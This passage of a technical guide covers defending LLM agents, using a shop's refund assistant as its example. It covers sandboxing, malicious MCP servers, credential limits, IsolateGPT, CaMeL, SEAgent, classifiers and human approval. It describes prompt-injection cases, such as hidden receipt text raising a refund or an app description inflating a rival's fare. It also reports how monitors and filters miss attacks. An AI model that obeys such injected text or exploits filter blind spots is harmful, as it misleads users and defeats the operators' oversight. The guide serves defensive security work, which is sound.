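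The practical choice is therefore to isolate the engine and the backend together. The shop can run both in a container or virtual machine and send prompts from the host over a local connection. A hostile backend could still read every prompt and change every answer, but it would have no direct access to the refund token or the customer database. Without an outgoing network connection, it also could not send the prompts directly to its maker.

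Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, built a stricter version for devices such as phones. The agent's code, the inference engine and the third-party applications each run in a separate *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory even the device's operating system can't read. This added less than 5.15% to the running time, compared with ordinary separate processes. No commercial chip offered the Arm feature the design needs, so they measured it on a prototype using a small development board, and the figure may not hold for a server with many accelerators. The design protects the weights and prompts from other suppliers and from the device, but it doesn't separate an engine from its own backend.

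### Code that runs before the first tool call

A local tool server starts running when the host launches it, before the model has chosen any tool, so approval prompts for tool calls come too late to control the launch.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) described malware distributed as MCP servers that posed as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The security company Apiiro had published its findings on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). A user had to copy a server from GitHub and tell an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to use it. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, the server started a hidden task on launch and fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. Both happened before the agent's first tool call.

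The malware included a credential stealer and a program that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900, although The Hacker News cautions that this is money received, not confirmed losses. The attack needed only a host that launched unreviewed code with all of the user's permissions, not a flaw in the agent or a hidden instruction to the model. A sandbox with no network access would have stopped the download, and one without access to the user's desktop would have kept the malware from accessing the clipboard.

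Skills can carry the same risk, sometimes as early as installation. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the security company AIR found tampered copies of popular Claude Code skills in 487 GitHub repositories. The installation command for one of them launched the malware, while another ran it each time the agent called the tool.

The host can also start acting on a project's contents before the user has agreed to trust the project. Rashidi describes two such flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since patched. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The other flaw let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user confirmed trust.

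An operator can avoid this by fixing the order of events:

1. Install the component in a separate environment that holds no credentials.
2. Create the sandbox, with its limits on files and network already in force.
3. Launch the component inside it.
4. Compare its tool definitions with the approved hashes.
5. Only then let the model see the tools.

A local MCP server normally reads its credentials from its environment at launch, so hostile code would have them from step 3 onward. For the first launch, the operator can supply dummy credentials and record which files and addresses the server tries to use. Malware can stay inactive during this trial, so the limits have to stay in place afterwards.

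### The dispute over MCP's local launch

A local MCP server exchanges messages with its host through *standard input and output* (STDIO), the text channels that every program has. The host has to start the server itself to use these channels, so the host's configuration contains a command to run. In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP handles this command is a design flaw.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports on OX's research, which began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users add a tool server by typing in its launch command and arguments. Any operating-system command a user entered there ran on the program's host machine, even when no tool server started. OX traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, which many other products use. It reported that it had run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, and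 that its work led to ten CVEs of high or critical severity.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected. It did not consider this a valid vulnerability because the change to the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". LangChain, the company whose adapter GPT Researcher used, also called it expected behaviour. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to say that developers are responsible for securing their code. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the problem.

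Anthropic's reply fits a person who edits a configuration file on their own laptop, since that person could have run the same command directly. It applies poorly to a web service, where a stranger may type the command, and it runs on someone else's machine without permission from anyone with authority over it.

The disagreement is therefore about who should guard against careless use. MCP's developer kits could refuse any launch command not on a list supplied by the developer. That would protect developers who never considered the danger, but it would break programs meant to let users add any server. It would also need rules for arguments, because many ordinary programs can be made to run other commands through their arguments.

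OX has the stronger argument on whether the kits should have safer defaults, but an operator can remove most of the danger without those defaults. Launch commands belong in configuration that only the operator can change, and the host should never build a launch command from a user's message, a tool's result or the model's output.

### Limiting what a credential can do

A sandbox limits what a component can reach on the operator's machine, but a credential gives access to systems elsewhere, and anyone who copies it gets the same access. The operator should therefore limit what each credential allows as if someone will eventually steal it.

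The refund vendor's token needs a *scope* (the set of actions a token permits) that covers only order lookups and refunds for this one shop. Lookups and refunds should also have separate tokens. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's automated workflows, where the tool server has read-only access and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes. The shop can similarly attach the read token to every lookup and keep the refund token in a small *refund service*, a separate process that checks the order and balance before it pays. A fault in the rest of the host then cannot directly expose the refund token.

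An attacker with read-only access can still find credentials in the data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that, in the incident behind the tampered Cursor extension, the attacker used a key to a read-only data store and found further credentials there.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. Suppose the vendor's server allows one refund every $d$ minutes, none larger than $a$. A thief who holds a token for its full lifetime of $T$ minutes can pay out at most

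$$L = a\left(\left\lfloor \frac{T}{d}\right\rfloor + 1\right).$$

If each refund is capped at $a=£50$ and refunds must be at least $d=3$ minutes apart, a ten-minute token allows four refunds, or £200, while a 30-day token allows 14,401, or about £720,000. The vendor's server has to enforce both limits, because a thief with the token can bypass the shop's host. Short token lifetimes help little if the attacker controls the refund service, which can keep requesting new tokens, so the shop also needs a daily refund limit that only a person can raise.

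Even ten minutes may be longer than the task needs. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, addresses *lingering authority*, which is permission that remains valid after its subtask ends. It issues time-limited tokens and revokes each one when the subtask closes. The shop could do the same by requesting a token for a single refund and cancelling it once the vendor replies.

The shop should never forward the customer's login token to the vendor. With that token the vendor could do anything the customer can do on the shop's website, such as change a delivery address, and the shop's records would show the customer doing it. The vendor should get a token issued for its own server, as MCP's authorization rules require.

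### An order number is not a right to a refund

Limited tokens don't remove the confused deputy, because the misuse happens through calls that the token permits. Suppose Asha placed order ORD-10000017 and Ben, another customer, types her order number into the chat:

1. The model proposes a lookup of ORD-10000017.
2. The order number fits the schema.
3. The host sends the call with the shop's valid token.
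4. The vendor's server verifies the token, finds the order and returns Asha's name and address.
5. The assistant shows them to Ben.

No component malfunctioned. A refund would work the same way, but Ben would gain less from it than from the lookup because the money would return to Asha's card.

The missing step is the ownership check from the refund contract, $\mathrm{owner}(o)=u$, where $u$ comes from the login session. The host needs to run it on every call, for lookups as well as refunds. The same check applies to a *handle*, an identifier that a server returns so that later calls can refer to the same thing, and that the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

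Suppose the vendor splits a refund into two functions. `prepare_refund` takes an order number and returns a handle, and `confirm_refund` takes only the handle. If the system checks ownership only in the first, anybody who obtains the handle can complete or disturb somebody else's refund:

| What the system checks | Ben looks up Asha's order | Ben confirms a refund that Asha prepared |
|---|---|---|
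| The shop's token | Allowed | Allowed |
| The token, plus ownership whenever a call names an order | Refused | Allowed |
| The token, plus ownership on every call | Refused | Refused |

A long random handle is hard to guess, but it is in the model's context and may appear in the model's output, logs and saved conversations. Kearns recommends treating handles as untrusted input. Each handle needs an owner, an expiry time and a way to delete it, and a handle that has expired or belongs to another user should fail cleanly.

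If the token identifies the customer as well as the shop, the vendor's server can add a second check that this customer owns the order or handle. If the vendor issues only one token per shop, every call must go through the shop's own check.

### IsolateGPT

Containers and tokens leave one shared space untouched, which is the model's context. Two well-sandboxed tools can still influence each other if one model reads text from both, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, divided the context as well as the code:

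1. The user's request goes to a trusted program called the *hub*. A model in the hub plans which application should handle the request and which others might help.
2. The hub starts a *spoke*, a separate process that contains one application, its own model instance and its own memory. With the user's permission, the hub passes on the data that the task needs.
3. If the application needs a function that it lacks, the spoke asks the hub for the function without naming another application. The hub returns the required message formats and a temporary identifier.
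4. The spoke sends its request in that format. The hub asks the user before passing it on, and the dialog carries a warning if the original plan did not include this exchange.
5. The second application's reply returns through the hub, again with permission.

Ordinary code with no model in it handles the messages at each end and drops malformed ones, so injected instructions can't make it accept them. The operating system limits each spoke's system calls, memory, processor time and file sizes, and a spoke may contact only its own application's web domain. Users can permanently allow two applications to exchange data, but irreversible actions such as sending an email always need fresh consent.

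Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two ride-booking applications. One application's description included an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fare, and the model followed it when the applications shared a context. With IsolateGPT the instruction had no effect, because it never reached the competitor's model. Isolation also prevented an accidental leak, in which a travel application received details of heart surgery that the user had given to a medical application.

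In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version with the same features but no isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks tried to control an application or to steal data from it or from the system's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and every dialog showed a warning.

The 7.6% is the share of attacks that a user could let through. The evaluation had no human participants and assumed that users refuse whenever they see a warning. If users approved one warned request in four, 1.9% of the attacks could go ahead. People who see many dialogs tend to click through them, so the real share would depend on how often harmless requests produce the same warning.

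Both versions completed the functional tests equally well, but the isolated one took longer:

| Type of request | Without isolation | With IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One application | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several applications | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Applications that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests, and a sample of requests cost 1.85 times as much. In the last two rows, nearly all the extra time went to additional planning and retrieving data from memory, much of it by the extra models, and very little to separating the processes. The tests granted every permission automatically, so the timings exclude the time a person needs to read a dialog. Current models are faster and cheaper than the GPT-4 of 2023, but a design that calls more models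 will still cost more.

The shop could use IsolateGPT's separate contexts but not its permission dialogs. IsolateGPT protects a user from applications, and the user decides which data the applications may exchange. The shop's user is a customer, who might be the attacker. Ben, for example, would approve a request to see Asha's order. The shop has to use its own records to decide whether to allow such requests. IsolateGPT also doesn't try to protect an application from harmful content that it reads, such as a hostile email in an email application.

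### How isolation holds up in deployed agents

In 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source personal agents by treating each as an operating system. The model is an untrusted user, tools are system calls, and the agent's runtime is the kernel, which should enforce the rules even if the model misbehaves. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times, with each attack coming from either a malicious skill or another person who could message the agent. They monitored the machine itself to see whether each attack worked.

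| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Designed for security, with WebAssembly tools | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small code base, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxes blocked most of the attacks they are meant to stop. Five of the attacks targeted the agent's program files, configuration, system prompt, environment variables or stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, one each against IronClaw and NemoClaw, and none against Nanobot. Pirch and colleagues attribute the successes against IronClaw and NemoClaw to minor mistakes. They had switched on Nanobot's sandbox because its documentation recommends doing so, and a user who kept the default settings would not have had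 that protection.

Two other attacks worked against all four agents. A person who could message the agent could read another user's conversation, and could make the agent send messages to outsiders. A container around the whole agent protects the machine from the agent, but it doesn't prevent either attack, because both users' data is inside the container and the agent is allowed to send messages.

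Personal agents usually serve one owner, so their developers may have given little thought to separating users. A shop's assistant serves thousands of customers and needs a fresh context, memory and set of temporary files for each one. The code that loads them should take the customer's identity from the login. The choice of model made some difference to the attacks. Pirch and colleagues mainly used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, but with GPT-5.5 they could not steal another user's conversation within their budget.

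Products from large companies have also failed security tests. Rashidi reports that the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents in 2026. An entry had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent, so persuading the model to say something forbidden did not count. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Operators of such products should therefore put their own security boundaries around them.

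### A specification for the shop's assistant

The shop moves the document converter out of the host and into a new container for each receipt. Docker, a common container program, can express most of the limits in one launch command:

```bash
docker run --rm \
  --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 10001 --memory 512m --pids-limit 32 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/7f3a/receipt.pdf,dst=/in.pdf,readonly \
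  converter@sha256:<approved hash>
```

The second and third lines remove the network and special privileges and make the container's files read-only. The fourth line sets an unprivileged user account, a memory limit and a maximum number of processes. The converter can read one receipt and writes its text to standard output. `--rm` deletes the container afterwards, so nothing from one customer's receipt remains for the next. The last line names the approved image by its hash.

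A small launcher, rather than the host, should run this command, because permission to control Docker usually gives control of the whole machine. The launcher accepts a receipt from the host, builds the command from fixed text, reads at most one megabyte of output and stops the container after 20 seconds. It does nothing else and holds no business credentials.

| Part | Where it runs | What it may reach | Credentials |
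|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Its own container, with separate context and memory for each customer | The engine, the launcher, the refund service, the order database and the vendor's lookup function | A read-only database account and a ten-minute token for lookups |
| Refund service | A separate process with its own user account | The order database and the vendor's refund function | A database account that can record refunds, and a token for one refund that expires within ten minutes |
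| Vendor's tool server | The vendor's machines | Only the fields that the host or refund service sends | Never the customer's login token; the server enforces the refund cap and rate limit |
| Document converter | A new container for each receipt | One read-only file and one output channel | None |
| Engine and accelerator backend | One container or virtual machine, with the accelerator attached | The model's files, the device, and prompts from the host; no outgoing connections | None |

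## Layering filters on calls and results

A sandbox limits what a component can reach. A *filter* examines one call or one result and lets it pass or stops it. Suppose Asha's £40 order, ORD-10000017, contained two £20 shirts and one arrived torn. She uploads her receipt and asks for £20 back. The converter turns the receipt into text, and the model reads it and proposes a refund of 2,000 pence. Up to five filters examine that call, and another examines the reply before the model reads it:

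| Filter | What it sees | What it cannot see | If it cannot finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The fields of the call | Whose order it is | Block the call |
| Fixed rule | The call and the shop's records | Where the model got the amount | Block the call |
| Data-flow rule | The source of each value in the call | Whether a value from a trusted source is correct | Block the call, and treat a value of unknown source as untrusted |
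| Classifier | The parts of the conversation that the host gives it | Anything the host leaves out | Send a refund to a member of staff, but let a lookup proceed |
| Human approval | What the screen shows | What the screen leaves out | Treat silence as a refusal |
| Result filter | The server's reply | Whether any money moved | Keep the reply from the model |

The classifier is the only filter that does not always have to fail closed. A lookup that reaches it has already passed the ownership rule, and blocking every lookup while the classifier is down would stop the assistant from answering anyone.

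If every filter must approve a call, their order affects how much time and computation the checks take, but not which calls get through. A format check takes microseconds, a classifier has to run a model, and a human reviewer needs minutes, so the fastest checks should run first. If a filter changes a call, for instance by filling in the amount, the host has to run the earlier checks again on the new version.

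An early filter can also do harm by approving too much. Claude Code users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any program to run. When a classifier replaces the prompts, Claude Code sets those broad rules aside, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The shop's rules should likewise be able to refuse a refund but not exempt one from later checks.

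### Checking headers at a gateway

The shop can also filter calls at a gateway, a program on the network between the host and the vendor's server. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, each request over HTTP repeats parts of its body in headers. Asha's refund would look roughly like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: refund_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"method": "tools/call",
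 "params": {"name": "refund_order",
            "arguments": {"order_number": "ORD-10000017",
                          "amount_pence": 2000}}}
```

The gateway can read the `Mcp-Name` header and apply a rule without parsing the request body. For example, it could let only the refund service call `refund_order` and limit refunds to 20 a minute. Google, which helped design the headers, says they let gateways route, limit and audit traffic with less delay.

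Filtering calls by their headers works only if the header and body agree. Suppose a faulty or compromised host sends a request with `lookup_order` in the header and `refund_order` in the body. The gateway approves a lookup, but the server acts on the body and pays a refund. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject mismatched requests with HTTP status 400 and error −32020.

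The gateway relies on the vendor's server to make this comparison. The shop can test this by sending a harmless lookup with the wrong tool name in the header and checking that the server refuses it. The protocol also recommends that a gateway reject any request that uses an older version or states no version, because the server isn't required to make the comparison for those requests.

A server can also ask clients to copy certain tool-call arguments into headers, such as a region or an account number. A gateway could use these headers to direct traffic, but a model or a hostile client may have influenced their values, so the Model Context Protocol forbids gateways and servers from trusting them for security decisions. If a header names an account, for example, the system must still check that the authenticated user may open it. Gateways and logging systems can read these headers, so a server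 shouldn't ask clients to put passwords or personal data in them.

A gateway is therefore good for broad rules about which program may call which tool and how often. The ownership and balance checks need the shop's database, so they stay in the refund service.

### CaMeL's two models and its interpreter

Asha's call passes the format check and the fixed rules, because the order is hers and £40 of it is still refundable. It would also pass if hidden text in the receipt had raised the amount to £35. A *data-flow rule* catches this by checking where the £35 came from.

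The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, from Google DeepMind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its two models and the program that connects them. For Asha's request it would work as follows:

1. A *privileged model* reads her request and the tool descriptions, but not the receipt. It writes a short Python program that contains every tool call the task might need.
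2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the receipt's text in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. When the program needs a fact from the receipt, such as the order number, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from the receipt inherits the receipt's record.
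5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy on the arguments and their records, and blocks the call if the policy refuses.

Hidden text in the receipt can't add a tool call, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the receipt. The text may influence which existing branch of the program runs, and it can change a value the quarantined model returns. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and found that untrusted text could still alter an argument in a correctly planned call. The policies in step 5 are meant to prevent such changes.

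Somebody has to write those policies. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, each is a Python function that receives the requested tool, its arguments and their records, and returns a decision with a reason. In outline, the shop's policy for refunds might be:

```python
def refund_policy(tool, args):
    if "receipt" in args["amount_pence"].sources:
        return deny("A document may not set the amount")
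    return allow()
```

A policy like this examines one call at a time. It can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as that the assistant must either pay or release every refund it reserves. The CaMeLoT system adds such rules by turning the privileged model's program into a diagram of its possible steps and checking the diagram before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\vee\text{amount tainted})\big),$$

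where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every possible run" and "tainted" means that the value depends on an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that lead to the violation, and the model can try to repair the plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces, and attacks hidden in tool results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), in an early summary, reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Other groups later confirmed most of this protection but found a larger drop in task performance.

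Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. With CaMeL in every agent but no policies, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have.

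On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Policies improve protection but reduce the number of tasks the system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. In runs without attacks, it completed the task in only 18 of 48, about half as many as with policies off. Another group found that CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

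Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of the protection comes from planning before reading. The banking tests contain 144 pairs of a task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would include, so the fixed plan usually defeats it. In the other 47, the plan already contains a call the attacker could misuse, and the outcome depends on the policies or the model.

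CaMeL fails at two main kinds of task. In the first, a document legitimately decides the action, as in "pay the bill in this file", which is impossible under a policy that forbids documents to choose a payee. In the second, a tool's reply has no known format. An ordinary agent can read the reply and adapt, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles the reply without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full return formats to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

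Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks by letting the plan state that it will trust a particular value from an untrusted source. Their own agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the file was forged. Tracking sources can't prevent this, because the user has told the agent to follow the file. The shop can avoid the problem by taking the price of the torn shirt from its own records.

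CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. If one agent writes instructions for another, text that the first treated as data can reach the second as a command. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending untrusted values separately from instructions, and no attack in their benchmark then succeeded.

CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is honest, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this assumption among CaMeL's gaps. The shop can't assume its customers are honest. If Ben asks for a refund on Asha's order, every value in the call comes from his own request, so a rule about sources would allow the call and the ownership check has to block it.

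### Forbidding dangerous combinations of tools

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an assistant that can both read a customer's order and send email can send the order to a stranger. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to address such combinations. It uses *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy determines what each program may do, and programs can't change it.

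Somebody first labels each tool. The labels state whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another. Before each call it looks for forbidden paths in the graph and then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. Two of its rules, in plain words, are:

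- after reading unfiltered material from outside, the agent may not write or execute anything of moderate or high sensitivity;
- after reading highly sensitive personal data, the agent may not send an email.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured task performance on a different benchmark, a version of API-Bank that puts each task into a single request. SEAgent's accuracy was about four points higher than the unprotected agent's on tasks with one tool or with three or more, and eight points lower on tasks with two. SEAgent's loss in task performance is much smaller than CaMeL's, but the benchmarks differ. The policies also targeted the kinds of attack in the test, and people had corrected the labels.

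SEAgent tracks paths between tools, whereas CaMeL tracks individual values. If the shop labeled the converter's output as external and unfiltered, SEAgent's first rule would block every refund that followed an upload, including Asha's, even if the host took the order number and amount from the shop's records. CaMeL could allow that refund because neither value came from the receipt. SEAgent's advantage is that the model can choose its next step after reading a result, and nobody has to know the result's format in advance.

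SEAgent's decisions depend heavily on how information sources are labelled. It wrongly blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so removing the false alarms this way would mean accepting the risk that a malicious edit could influence the agent's actions.

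Two of SEAgent's assumptions don't suit the refund server. It allows any call that matches no policy, and it assumes that the tools themselves come from a trusted supplier. The shop should reverse the default for payments and list the combinations it permits:

| After the assistant has read | It may not | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an upload | Request a refund | The host takes the order and amount from the shop's records |
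| A customer's order | Send a message outside the shop | The message goes to that customer's address on file |
| A reply from one vendor | Call another vendor's tool | The operator has approved that pair |

The host can enforce much of this by removing the forbidden tool from the model's list as soon as the assistant reads the material in the left-hand column.

### Classifiers on calls

Asha's refund now satisfies every rule but may still be a bad idea, perhaps because it is her fourth torn shirt this month. A *classifier*, a model that labels a call as acceptable or suspicious, can detect patterns that nobody wrote a rule for.

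The classifier's input matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that hostile text in them can't influence the classifier, and removes the agent's own comments so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad call. But the classifier then can't determine where a value came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

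Claude Code's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, but a customer of the shop can't authorise a refund. The shop's classifier should instead receive the proposed call and the relevant facts from the shop's records, such as the number of earlier refunds.

Anthropic has published several measurements of its classifier on calls. Its undated post on building the system describes tests on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The August 2026 post adds synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and a study with paid testers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far worse result from a stress test on ambiguous permission requests in software operations.

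| Test | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond what users had asked for | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios, as reported by Machine Heart | 81% |

The miss rate depends on the test. Blatant data theft is easier for a classifier to detect than an action the user may or may not have meant to permit. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Many of the risky changes in Machine Heart's account were file edits, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier.

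The same classifier stopped 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls, a figure it keeps low by working in two stages. A fast stage stops 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower stage reviews only the calls that the fast stage stopped. The slower stage can release a call but can't catch one that the fast stage missed, so it raised the miss rate on the 52 real actions from 6.6% to 17%. The shop can be stricter, since a false alarm only sends the refund to a member of staff.

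### Human approval

The approver has to be a member of staff, since Asha would approve her own refund. The approval screen should show the exact call and the facts from the shop's records. If it shows only the model's summary, a receipt that misled the model can also mislead the approver. Each approval should cover only that one call, so changing the amount cancels it.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the August 2026 post. Most of the requests are harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless.

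The study with testers is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default.

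Users are more careful with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The shop should therefore ask staff about only a few refunds and let them judge each case as a whole. If the classifier flags 10 refunds out of 1,000, an employee can look at the history of each of those 10 customers, which nobody would do for all 1,000. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

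### Filtering what the model reads

The result filter runs twice in Asha's case, once on the receipt's text before the model proposes anything and once on the refund server's reply. It must also cover error messages, because the server writes those too.

The refund reply is the easier of the two to filter, because the shop's strict output schema already rules out most bad replies. If the reply fails the schema check, the host withholds it from the model and keeps the amount reserved, since the vendor may already have paid the refund.

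A classifier can help screen the receipt, which is free text. Anthropic describes a probe in Claude Code that scans files, web pages and tool results. When something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to the model's context but still passes the text along. A false alarm then does little harm, but hostile text still reaches the model, so the defense depends on the model acting on the warning. The shop can be stricter by withholding the text of a suspicious receipt and having the assistant ask Asha to type her order number.

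Neither of Anthropic's posts gives a miss rate for this probe alone. The nearest measurement is a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With both the probe and the classifier on calls working, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without those filters, so the test is very weak evidence of how much the filters add.

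In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review, which may perform differently.

### When filters miss the same calls

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of bad calls. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

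$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001=0.1\%.$$

Now suppose that half of each filter's misses are the same calls, perhaps because all three rely on similar models. Those calls are 5% of all bad calls, and every filter misses them. If the remaining misses are independent, the total is

$$0.05+0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3\approx 0.0501.$$

Out of 1,000 bad calls, about 50 get through instead of 1. Adding a fourth and fifth filter with the same weakness would barely change this, because almost all of the remaining calls are ones that every filter misses.

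Anthropic's study with testers allows a similar calculation with real data. The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about

$$1{,}053\times\frac{910}{1{,}053}\times\frac{116}{1{,}053}\approx 100.$$

The classifier and the testers both missed 110 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the commands that the classifier let through, but would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Adding the testers to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

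False alarms add up as well. If three filters each stop 1% of good calls independently, together they stop

$$1-0.99^3\approx 3\%.$$

With 1,000 honest refund requests a day, about 30 customers have to wait. Overlap between filters reduces this number, because two filters that stop the same good call delay only one customer.

The shop gains most from filters that use different information. The ownership rule checks the database, the data-flow rule checks the history of each value, and the classifier looks for unusual behaviour. A receipt that fools the model has no direct effect on the database. Three classifiers that all read the receipt are more likely to fail on the same receipt. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its two filters, since the classifier on calls never reads the text that the probe examines. Neither post reports how often both filters miss the same attack.

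### The case for detection and the case for fixed rules

Detection is useful when nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. A coding agent may need any of thousands of commands, and whether a command is safe depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that its classifier stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier also stopped an agent from using a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. A rule could have blocked either action, but only if somebody had foreseen it. Detection also needs no labels or policies for each new tool, and it leaves most tasks unaffected.

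A filter's weakness is that an attacker can keep trying. According to Ji and colleagues, adaptive testing, in which the tester adjusts the attack to the defence, has defeated many detectors. A low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't predict the miss rate against someone who studies the filter.

A fixed rule does not depend on how persuasive a text is. If the refund service never accepts an amount from a receipt, no wording in a receipt can change the amount. An auditor can read the rule, and the shop can test it with a few calls. However, rules take work to write, and they block some useful tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests, switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the share of banking tasks that it completed. Rules also fail if their author forgets a case or labels a tool wrongly.

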